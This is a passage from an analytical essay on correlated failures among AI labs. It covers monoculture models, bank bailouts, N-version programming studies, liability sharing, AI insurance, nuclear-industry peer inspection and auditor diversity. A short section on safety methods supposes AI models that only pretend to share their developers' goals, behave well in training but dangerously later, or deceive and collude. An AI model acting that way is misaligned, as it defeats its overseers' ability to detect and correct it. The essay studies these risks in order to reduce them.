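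The losses also tend to be small. The firms lose 0.7% in the example, and about 4% in one that Kleinberg and Raghavan give. Kleinberg and Raghavan can also construct cases where hiring is worth less than nothing, if bad employees cost more than they produce. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) measures the loss in a more general version of the model, where firms can differ and combine several sources of advice, and concludes that monoculture is "not that bad". *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) also argues that the harm is modest when firms can choose rationally whether to adopt the common technology.

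This mechanism only works if one firm's choice uses something up. A hired candidate is no longer available to other firms, but a software library is as useful to the second lab as to the first. The closest parallel is a search for faults. Suppose two labs check the same library and publish what they find. One tool finds 60% of the faults, and two others each find 50%, independently of each other. Together, the labs find 60% if both use the best tool, but 75% if each uses a different one of the other two. If each lab judged tools only by its own results, both would choose the best tool and more faults would remain in the library.

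### Failing together to be rescued

Firms may also choose the same risks because they expect better treatment if they all fail. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail — an analysis of time-inconsistency in bank closure policies*, model two banks that can lend to the same industry or to different ones. The industries are equally risky, and the banks' results are independent unless they choose the same industry, in which case they succeed or fail together.

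When one bank fails, the other buys it cheaply and makes a profit S. When both fail, only outsiders who would run them less well are left to buy them. If that would waste more than a rescue would cost, the regulator rescues both, and each bank's owners keep something worth R. Let a be the probability that a bank's first investment succeeds. Lending to the same industry raises the probability of a joint failure by a(1 − a) and lowers a bank's probability of surviving alone by the same amount. The gain from making the same choice is therefore

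a(1 − a)(R − S).

Banks choose the same risk if R exceeds S, however likely failure is. In the earlier model of two labs, customer switching did not affect a lab's preference for correlation, because the lab could lose customers as well as win them. Here the owners of a bank that fails alone get nothing whether or not its customers leave, so only the chance to profit from a rival's failure matters.

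The regulator would like to promise not to rescue either bank, since the banks would then choose different industries. But the banks don't believe the promise, because a rescue is the cheaper option once both have failed. The regulator can instead reduce R by taking a larger share of the rescued banks. But if it takes too much, the owners no longer have enough at stake to run the banks well.

A bank's size also affects whether it wants to resemble other banks. A large bank can buy a small one, but not the reverse, and the regulator may rescue the large bank even if it fails alone. So if the small bank fails, it wants the large one to fail at the same time, while the large bank wants to be different from the small one. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite evidence that regional US banks followed 24 large banks in lending to poorer countries before the debt crisis of 1982.

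*Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) studies help that a government can't direct at particular banks, such as lower interest rates. The benefit of this help grows with the amount of risky borrowing, but much of the cost is fixed, so the government steps in when many banks are exposed. Each bank that takes the risk makes a rescue more likely, which makes the risk more attractive to the others.

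A delay to a new safety rule could work the same way for AI labs. Suppose a delay does the government 25 units of harm and brings it 10 units of benefit for each lab that isn't ready. It will delay the rule only if at least three of five labs aren't ready. A lab therefore has little reason to prepare if it expects three others to be unprepared, but it has to be ready if it expects all the others to be.

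### Would AI labs be forgiven?

Expected leniency may not explain much of what labs share, although a government might be as reluctant to shut down several labs at once as it is to shut down several banks. Labs may not need a rescue, because repairing the shared component may be enough to get them running again. A joint failure can also frighten the public into demanding stricter rules. Leniency seems most likely after failures that inconvenience people without terrifying them. It is unlikely after a catastrophe, and it would do little for a lab that had been ruined.

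The two industries the banks choose between are equally risky, so only the hope of rescue gives them a reason to choose the same one. Labs already have ordinary reasons to share components, such as lower risk and cost, so several labs using the same testing firm is not evidence that they expect leniency. Leniency would make a lab choose a shared component that fails twice as often as its own only if it cut the lab's loss from each failure by more than half.

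Courts could have a similar effect if they excused any lab that did what the rest of the industry did. In US negligence law, following custom is usually evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence. In the best-known case, from 1932, the T.J. Hooper and another tug lost their barges in a storm that working radios would have warned them about. Few tugs carried working radios at the time, but the court still found the owner at fault, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to take precautions. Medicine has been the main exception, since courts have traditionally judged doctors by the customs of their profession.

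A lab that hired a popular testing firm would therefore get some protection in court, though probably less once the firm's faults were public. Reputation may matter more. Acharya and Yorulmazer mention earlier models in which managers copy each other because the market forgives bad results when a whole sector has them. This incentive doesn't depend on a rescue or a court case. A manager who chose the same supplier as everyone else can point out that other labs had the same failure, but one whose unusual in-house system fails has to explain why the lab built it.

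### What labs gain by sharing

The shared component in the first example is safer than the in-house ones, possibly because the labs test it together. Suppose a component starts with an 8% risk of failure and each round of testing halves it. If three labs each test their own component once, each component's risk falls to 4%. If they spend the same three rounds on one shared component, its risk falls to 1%. If one lab free-rides by skipping its round, the risk is 2%. If two free-ride, it is 4%, so the labs have saved money but are no safer than with their own components, and they now all fail together. The benefit of sharing therefore depends on whether the labs keep contributing to the component's upkeep.

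A shared component also needs only one repair, as Irregular's faulty evaluation did. And labs can share a tool while still using their separate judgments. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* considers a common hiring algorithm that averages the estimates firms would otherwise make separately. As it combines more estimates, the probability that it picks only the best candidates approaches 1. Labs could combine several independent safety tests into one shared assessment instead of relying on a single tester. The benefit would depend on how independent the tests were.

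### How different are separate components?

The 0.0064% in the first example assumes that in-house components fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption for software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing the work with each other. Each program ran on the same million test cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test case 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have been expected about 126 times.

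On two test cases, eight programs failed at once. Programmers at different universities made the same mistakes, which often involved geometry, such as overlooking one of the ways in which three points can lie on a line. The result applies to one small program, and supporters of using multiple versions criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the technique might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

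*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Five agent systems, using many different models and three programming languages, produced 48 working programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake of drawing a circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Changing the agent or the language often did not prevent shared failures, and many pairs of programs from different agents failed on exactly the same cases.

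Diversity still helped: when the researchers took a majority vote within every possible set of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per set. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the individual programs' failures, and without it their average would have been about 173. About 68% of the sets never failed, while the rest failed on about 416 cases on average. Voting removes mistakes that only one program makes but not those that a majority share. If the programs' failures had been independent, the average set would have failed on fewer than one case in a million.

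Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains that separate organisations can fail together without sharing any code because some problems are hard for everyone. Suppose one situation in ten is hard, and two systems each fail in 60% of hard situations and never in easy ones. Each system then fails 6% of the time overall. If these failures were independent, both systems would fail together 0.36% of the time. They actually do so 3.6% of the time, ten times as often, even if their failures are independent within the hard situations. If the situations that were hard for one system were easy for the other, the two would never fail together, which is better than independence. Choosing methods with different weaknesses can therefore be more useful than choosing different suppliers, who may have trained their models on much the same data.

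If the labs' in-house components had a common weakness that made all of them fail with probability 2%, half of each one's total risk, building separately would no longer reduce the chance of a joint failure. The labs would then do better by sharing the 2% component on every measure in the first table. They would find it hard to check whether their components had such a weakness. Even if the components failed independently, all three would fail together with probability 0.0064% a year, or about once in 15,600 years, so a long record without a joint failure would be little evidence of independence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, similarly argue that when the required failure rate is extremely low, experiments cannot show that separately written versions of life-critical software fail independently.

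### Safety methods that fail in the same conditions

Many methods for making AI models safe may also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai's comparison suggests that the cheapest methods have the most weaknesses in common. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model share almost all the failure conditions that Dung and Mai considered. All three depend on a model's work being easier to judge than to do, and any of them could fail if a model only pretends to share its developer's goals.

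Representation engineering, which reads and alters a model's internal representations, has different weaknesses from debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Dung and Mai suggest combining the two. Together they would cover most of the conditions, but both could still fail if a model behaved well in training and dangerously in new situations.

Methods that depart further from current practice seem to share fewer weaknesses, but they cost more or produce less capable systems. If only one lab adopted such a method, it might fall behind its rivals, while they would benefit from having a lab that didn't fail the same way they did. This is the same problem as in the first example, where society wanted one lab to be different but no lab wanted to pay for it.

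The comparison is only exploratory. It includes iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems. The summary table lists this method as safe from deception and from collusion between systems, but according to the text, both could occur. Safety methods may therefore be less diverse than they appear.

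## Liability, regulation, insurance and joint bodies

A lab that repairs a shared component, or builds an unusual one of its own, pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Regulators, courts, insurers and the labs themselves can change who pays for safety work and who pays when it isn't done. But a badly designed rule can shift the work from one company that could do it for everyone to several that must each do it separately.

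### How a weak rule can lower safety

Many AI products are made by one company that trains a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for uses such as medicine or law. Lawmakers must decide which of them a safety rule should bind. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a weak rule that binds only the adapting company can make the product less safe.

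In this model, a supplier first chooses how much performance and safety to build into its AI model, and a downstream firm can then add more of both. Revenue grows with performance and safety, and the two companies share it. Each company pays for what it adds, and its cost rises with the square of the amount. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for the supplier's AI model, the finished product, or both.

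The table works through the paper's simplest example, in which revenue equals performance plus safety and the companies split it equally.

| Minimum safety | Supplier adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Supplier's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.40 for the product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| 0.50 for the supplier | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.313 | 0.500 |
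| 0.50 for the supplier, 1.00 for the product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

Without a rule, the downstream firm adds 0.25 of safety whatever the supplier has done, so a supplier that spends less on safety ends up with a less valuable product. Under a minimum of 0.40, the downstream firm has to fill any gap the supplier leaves. The supplier can stop spending on safety, and the product's safety falls by only 0.10. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe than it would be without a rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that every version of the game with such costs has some weak rule that reduces safety, provided both companies would invest in both performance and safety without a rule.

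In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both companies' profits rise. Without the rule, the companies could not reach this result by promising each other to do more. The downstream firm moves last and would then earn more by adding only 0.25, so its promise would not be believable.

The damage can be greater if more firms depend on the supplier. With three identical downstream firms and no rule, the supplier would add 0.75, because it earns revenue from all three, and each product would reach 1.00. A minimum just above 0.625 would lead the supplier to add nothing, so each firm would have to do all the safety work itself. The products would be over a third less safe, even though the total cost of safety work would rise from 0.75 to about 1.17.

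### Why Tsoy finds no backfire

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a different conclusion by analyzing a market in which competing firms buy access to one provider's language model. Both the provider and the firms can collect data to train it to be safer. More data makes accidents rarer, but each extra data point helps less than the last and costs the same. Each firm therefore has a target level of safety, beyond which more data would cost more than it saved.

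If the provider does more, the firms do less and still end up at their target, unless the provider's work alone exceeds it. A legal minimum has no effect unless it is above the target, in which case it makes the product safer. Either way, the provider invests at least as much as before.

The models disagree mainly because downstream firms respond differently to their suppliers. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firm adds a fixed amount of safety work, so a minimum standard gives the supplier a new opportunity to free-ride, whereas Tsoy's model already has firms making up any shortfall from their target. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's quadratic costs and its lack of competition and detailed bargaining. The costs probably matter most, because a fixed target requires each extra unit of safety work to cost the same, while Tsoy's result holds under other assumptions about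 how quickly accidents become rarer.

Neither paper has data on which response is more realistic. A firm that puts the same filter on every model it buys resembles the one in Laufer and colleagues' model, while a firm that tests until the error rate is acceptable resembles Tsoy's. It would help to know how much, if at all, customers cut back their own checks when a supplier improves its model.

Tsoy's provider can still invest too little, because it pays for safety work before negotiating its fees and captures only part of the work's value to its customers. If it charges subscriptions and gets a share φ of the gain from each deal, and its customers do some safety work themselves, it collects a fraction φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the data that would maximise the industry's profit. Here ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data transfer to its customers' tasks. If φ and ρ are both one half,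 the provider collects a quarter of the profit-maximising amount.

The provider's underinvestment is wasteful but not dangerous, because customers make up the shortfall, each paying for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. Tsoy suggests subsidizing the provider, which the regulator could partly fund by taxing the industry.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement. The reassuring result therefore covers errors such as toxic text or unqualified legal advice, which happen often enough for a firm to learn what they cost. For rare disasters, a firm may have little idea what its target should be.

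Labs are downstream firms when they hire a testing company or buy data. A regulator that doesn't know which model describes them can start with a moderate standard for the supplier alone, which doesn't lower safety in either model. Adding a standard for the lab can still backfire in Laufer and colleagues' model if both standards are weak. In the example above, minimums of 0.10 for the supplier and 0.40 for the product would again reduce final safety to 0.40. Very strict standards could drive suppliers out of the market in either model.

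### Liability when a lab cannot pay

Liability gives a lab a reason to prevent harm, but only up to the value of what it owns. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the damages it owes. Suppose a lab with assets of $50 billion could cause a catastrophe costing $500 billion. Cutting the probability by one percentage point would be worth $5 billion to society but only $0.5 billion to the lab. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the same cut would still be worth only $0.5 billion to the lab.

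Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a frontier lab cannot pay all the damages it owes, the other frontier labs pay the rest. Riskier labs would pay larger shares. The proposal follows the model of US state guaranty associations, in which solvent insurers help pay claims that insolvent ones owe. Friedman expects labs to respond by monitoring each other, sharing safety tools and perhaps insuring each other.

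If the responsible lab has to exhaust its own assets first, its direct incentive stays the same. The proposal works by giving rival labs a stake in that lab's safety. Friedman considers a single failing lab, but the same rule can apply to a fault in a common supplier. The table assumes that five equally risky labs have $50 billion each and that each failing lab causes $100 billion of harm.

| $ billion | Only the failing lab pays | Shared residual liability |
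|---|---|---|
| Victims recover if one lab fails | 50 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Victims recover if all five fail | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Gain to each lab from removing a 1% risk that a shared fault ruins one of them at random | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Gain to each lab from removing a 1% risk that it ruins all five | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When all five labs fail together, no solvent lab is left to pay for the others, so shared liability gives victims no more compensation and the labs no extra reason to repair the component. It helps only if the fault would ruin some labs and spare others. Even then, each lab gains only $0.2 billion from a repair worth $1 billion to society, and the labs would have to agree on how to split the cost. Monitoring raises the same difficulty, because a lab that investigates a rival bears the whole cost while protecting all the others.

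How shares are set also matters. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from measures such as computing power, the number of parameters in a lab's models, and AI revenue. These are easy to observe, but they measure a lab's size better than its care, so a lab could not reduce its share by checking its testing firm more thoroughly.

Friedman's main safeguard against moral hazard, the temptation to take more risk when others bear the losses, is to make a failing lab use up its own assets before anyone else pays. But Friedman also considers keeping a failed lab running in some cases, such as when it is close to a major safety breakthrough. That exception could weaken the deterrent, as expected rescues do for banks, although the lab might have to repay its peers over time.

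A court or legislature could instead make the supplier pay. In Tsoy's model, splitting existing liability between the supplier and its customers changes neither safety nor profits, because the supplier recovers its share through higher fees. But this assumes both sides can pay. If a lab could pay $40 billion in damages and the law moved half of that to a testing firm worth $1 billion, the two together would stand to lose only $21 billion. The split would weaken deterrence unless victims could collect the full amount from either company.

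### Why correlated losses are hard to insure

An insurer can replace an uncertain loss with a predictable premium because most of its customers' losses don't happen together. Suppose it covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, $210 million is enough to cover them in more than 999 years out of 1,000.

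Now suppose a single shared fault accounts for a tenth of each firm's risk. Expected claims are still $100 million, but in one year out of 1,000 every firm claims at once, and the insurer owes $10 billion. If keeping that $10 billion available costs 5% a year, the insurer must spend $500 million annually, five times the expected claims. The firms might reasonably refuse to pay a premium that high even if everyone agreed on the risk.

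In practice, nobody knows the risk well, whereas insurers covering hurricanes at least have records of past storms. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that a failure at a model provider could affect all its customers without an outside trigger, and that such failures have no obvious scale of severity.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for over 80% of the market for the foundation models that businesses use. Insurers currently limit their exposure to AI failures with exclusions and low payout limits, in the tens of millions of dollars. The paper recommends that, for now, policies exclude losses from failures of upstream model providers.

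Such an exclusion leaves the customer with a reason to choose its provider carefully, since the customer bears the excluded loss, but the insurer gains nothing by inspecting the provider. An insurer that covers only a firm's own mistakes will reward the firm's own precautions and ignore the upkeep of shared components.

An insurer that paid for better information about shared risks would get only part of the benefit, because the information would help every insurer. Models of correlated losses are therefore also a public good. Trout and colleagues estimate that at most fifty people in the world work full time on failures that emerge from interactions between many AI agents. They want insurers to fund this research jointly and to map which businesses depend on which models, cloud services and tools.

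Insurers have paid for shared research before. In 1959 they founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests gave carmakers a reason to build safer cars. But insurers have also kept claims data from each other when they thought the data gave them an advantage, as in the early years of cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues think such advantages will fade quickly in AI because the data soon become outdated. Insurers may therefore be more willing to share their data, but the shared data will also be less useful.

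### Could an insurer pay for the repair?

An insurer that covers many users of a component has a stronger incentive to repair it than any single user does. In the earlier example with three labs, a repair cost 20 and saved 21.3 in total, but no single lab would pay for it. An insurer that covered all three would receive most of the benefit through lower claims and could recover the rest through premiums.

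But labs with full cover would have no financial reason to take private care. The repair would then reduce claims by only 19.2, less than its cost. The insurer would pay for the repair only if it could also require private care as a condition of cover. If each lab had a different insurer, the insurers would face the same free-riding problem as the labs.

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that coverage creates. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and funded research, while others have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged clients to hide information.

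Trout proposes compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophic risks, preferably through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Labs could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through wholly owned subsidiaries. A single mutual would see all the labs' exposures and benefit from any repair. But the labs would own the body meant to discipline them, and if they all failed together, it would be as short of money as they were.

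The 2026 proposal from Trout and colleagues therefore adds other sources of money. Catastrophe bonds would pay investors interest in ordinary years and use the investors' capital to cover losses after a specified disaster. Governments would cover the largest losses. Trout and colleagues say private markets could bear catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain. The five labs that fail together in the liability example would cause losses far beyond that.

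Both Trout's article and the 2026 proposal deserve some caution because Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops standards for AI insurance. The company would benefit from an insurance mandate or from insurers adopting its standard. The 2026 proposal discloses this interest. Its many co-authors include people at other insurers, universities and AI labs, though not all of them endorse every claim.

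History offers some support for mutual insurance among AI labs. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged brick construction and better firefighting. Fire could spread from a careless owner's house to a careful one's, so a mutual that insured both had reason to reduce fire risk across the whole street. An AI mutual would have a similar reason to look for faults that could affect several labs.

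### The nuclear industry's inspectors

US nuclear operators faced a similar problem after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in March 1979. The accident threatened the whole industry's future, and later that year the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants.

INPO sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other operators to each plant, usually about every two years. It rates the plants and shows the industry's chief executives how they compare. Its detailed reports are confidential, which makes it easier for staff to speak openly. Operators also have a financial reason to care about the ratings, because their mutual insurer takes them into account. The industry also has a form of shared residual liability. Since 1975, every operator has had to contribute, up to a cap, if an accident at any US plant causes damage beyond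 that plant's own insurance.

The record of US nuclear reactors since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 is encouraging. They produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to less than one. No US commercial reactor has had another accident as serious.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules at the same time, operators gained experience, and competition in electricity markets later gave plant owners more reason to avoid shutdowns. INPO covered every operator, so there was no comparison group.

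The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows both the strength and the limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticised its management for years, but the plant shut down only when the regulator ordered it to in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. Inspections by INPO and the regulator also missed a serious fault at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

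In INPO's early years, most nuclear operators had local monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping one another. In the earlier two-lab model, this means M was close to zero. A lab that shares a fix, by contrast, may help a rival win the race. The operators also knew that a regulator could close their plants if peer pressure failed.

Nuclear insurance offers some hope that insurers can assess risks with little data. Trout and colleagues report that insurers were rating nuclear incidents remarkably accurately by the 1970s, and credit this partly to the insurers' own engineers and on-site inspections.

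### What labs can do together

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways for labs to cooperate directly. They can test each other's models (as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025), report incidents to each other, share computing power for safety research, set common standards, or agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also belong to a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 it announced an agreement to share safety information, but few details are public.

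Cooperation lets labs split the cost of maintaining shared components and see whether others are contributing. It can start with the few labs whose failures would do the most damage elsewhere, since their participation is the most likely to lead the rest to join.

Antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from colluding, makes some of this cooperation risky. Felstead's four main concerns are agreements to restrict output, fix prices or divide markets, and exchanges of commercially sensitive information. Two labs that publish a fix for a shared library run little risk on any of these, but if they agree to delay their next models, they are restricting output, even if they do it for safety. The legal risk is therefore greatest for mutual slowdowns, which matter most in the models of racing and pacing.

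Even a small chance of antitrust prosecution may deter labs from cooperating. Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 for guidance on what they would permit. That year, the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Friedman thinks genuine safety cooperation would probably be lawful under the "rule of reason", under which courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt.

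A broad exemption could let labs agree on standards that only large companies can afford, or agree that an expensive test is unnecessary. An exemption limited to sharing faults, fixes and test results would avoid much of this danger, but it would not allow labs to slow down together.

### Duties to report faults

A testing firm that finds a fault in its systems may prefer not to tell customers who haven't noticed it. SC Media proposes contracts that require testing firms to notify every customer whose tests went through a faulty configuration, even if the fault was discovered during work for someone else. Most current clauses cover only incidents in the customer's own project.

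Such a duty is useful only if the testing firm can work out whom to notify. The article therefore also recommends that the firm keep a dated record of each test, showing the version of the environment, its network access, the permitted targets and the model's safeguards. Customers would have the right to ask which of their past tests a newly discovered fault had affected. Expecting such requests would give the firm a reason to keep good records from the start.

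Suppose five labs use the same testing environment, and each has a 20% chance of finding a fault in it during a year. If they keep their findings to themselves, each lab's chance of learning about the fault stays at 20%. If they share every finding with each other, it rises to 67%. Some labs might then search less and rely on the others, but sharing would leave them worse informed only if each lab's own chance of finding the fault fell below about 4%.

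Reporting duties can also discourage a company from looking for faults in its own systems, because it doesn't have to report what it never finds. Contracts can counter this by requiring regular checks as well as disclosure. Another approach comes from aviation, where NASA runs a confidential system for pilots and other staff to report mistakes. Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymous equivalent for AI. They also want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents, since companies are unlikely to volunteer facts that could badly damage their reputation.

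A fixed reporting deadline would help with the timing problem seen in car recalls, where companies gain by waiting for another firm to announce first. Who receives the report also matters. The EU's AI Act includes duties to report serious incidents, but Trout and colleagues note that much of the data will be visible only to the authorities. If a regulator kept a report about a shared component to itself, the component's other users would remain exposed.

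### One auditor as a shared component

The White House Accord promises outside auditors. The number of auditors matters because, if all the labs used the same one, its mistakes could affect all of them.

Suppose five labs each have the same kind of dangerous fault, and an auditor has a 10% chance of missing it. If five auditors each check one lab and err independently, the chance that at least one fault is missed is 41%, and the chance that all five are missed is almost zero. If one auditor checks every lab and either catches all five faults or misses all five, both chances are 10%. As with other shared components, a single auditor is worse only if the main danger is that all the labs fail together.

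A single auditor's mistakes are also easier to find. Suppose one blind spot has caused the auditor to miss a fault at each of five labs, and a second auditor with different methods and the same 10% chance of missing a fault re-examines one lab. The second auditor has a 90% chance of exposing the blind spot, and with it all five faults. If the original mistakes were independent, the same spot check would find only 18% of the missed faults on average. The labs could therefore keep many of the benefits of a common auditor by paying for an occasional second opinion.

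The second auditor has to differ from the first in how it audits. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns insurers that buying from several vendors does not diversify the risk from a foundation model that all the vendors use. Two auditors that rely on the same AI model to read transcripts could have the same problem. The paper suggests that insurers measure this dependence by replacing the shared model with separately trained ones, keeping everything else fixed, and comparing the predictions. Auditors could run the same test on transcripts with known faults and check whether they still miss the same ones.
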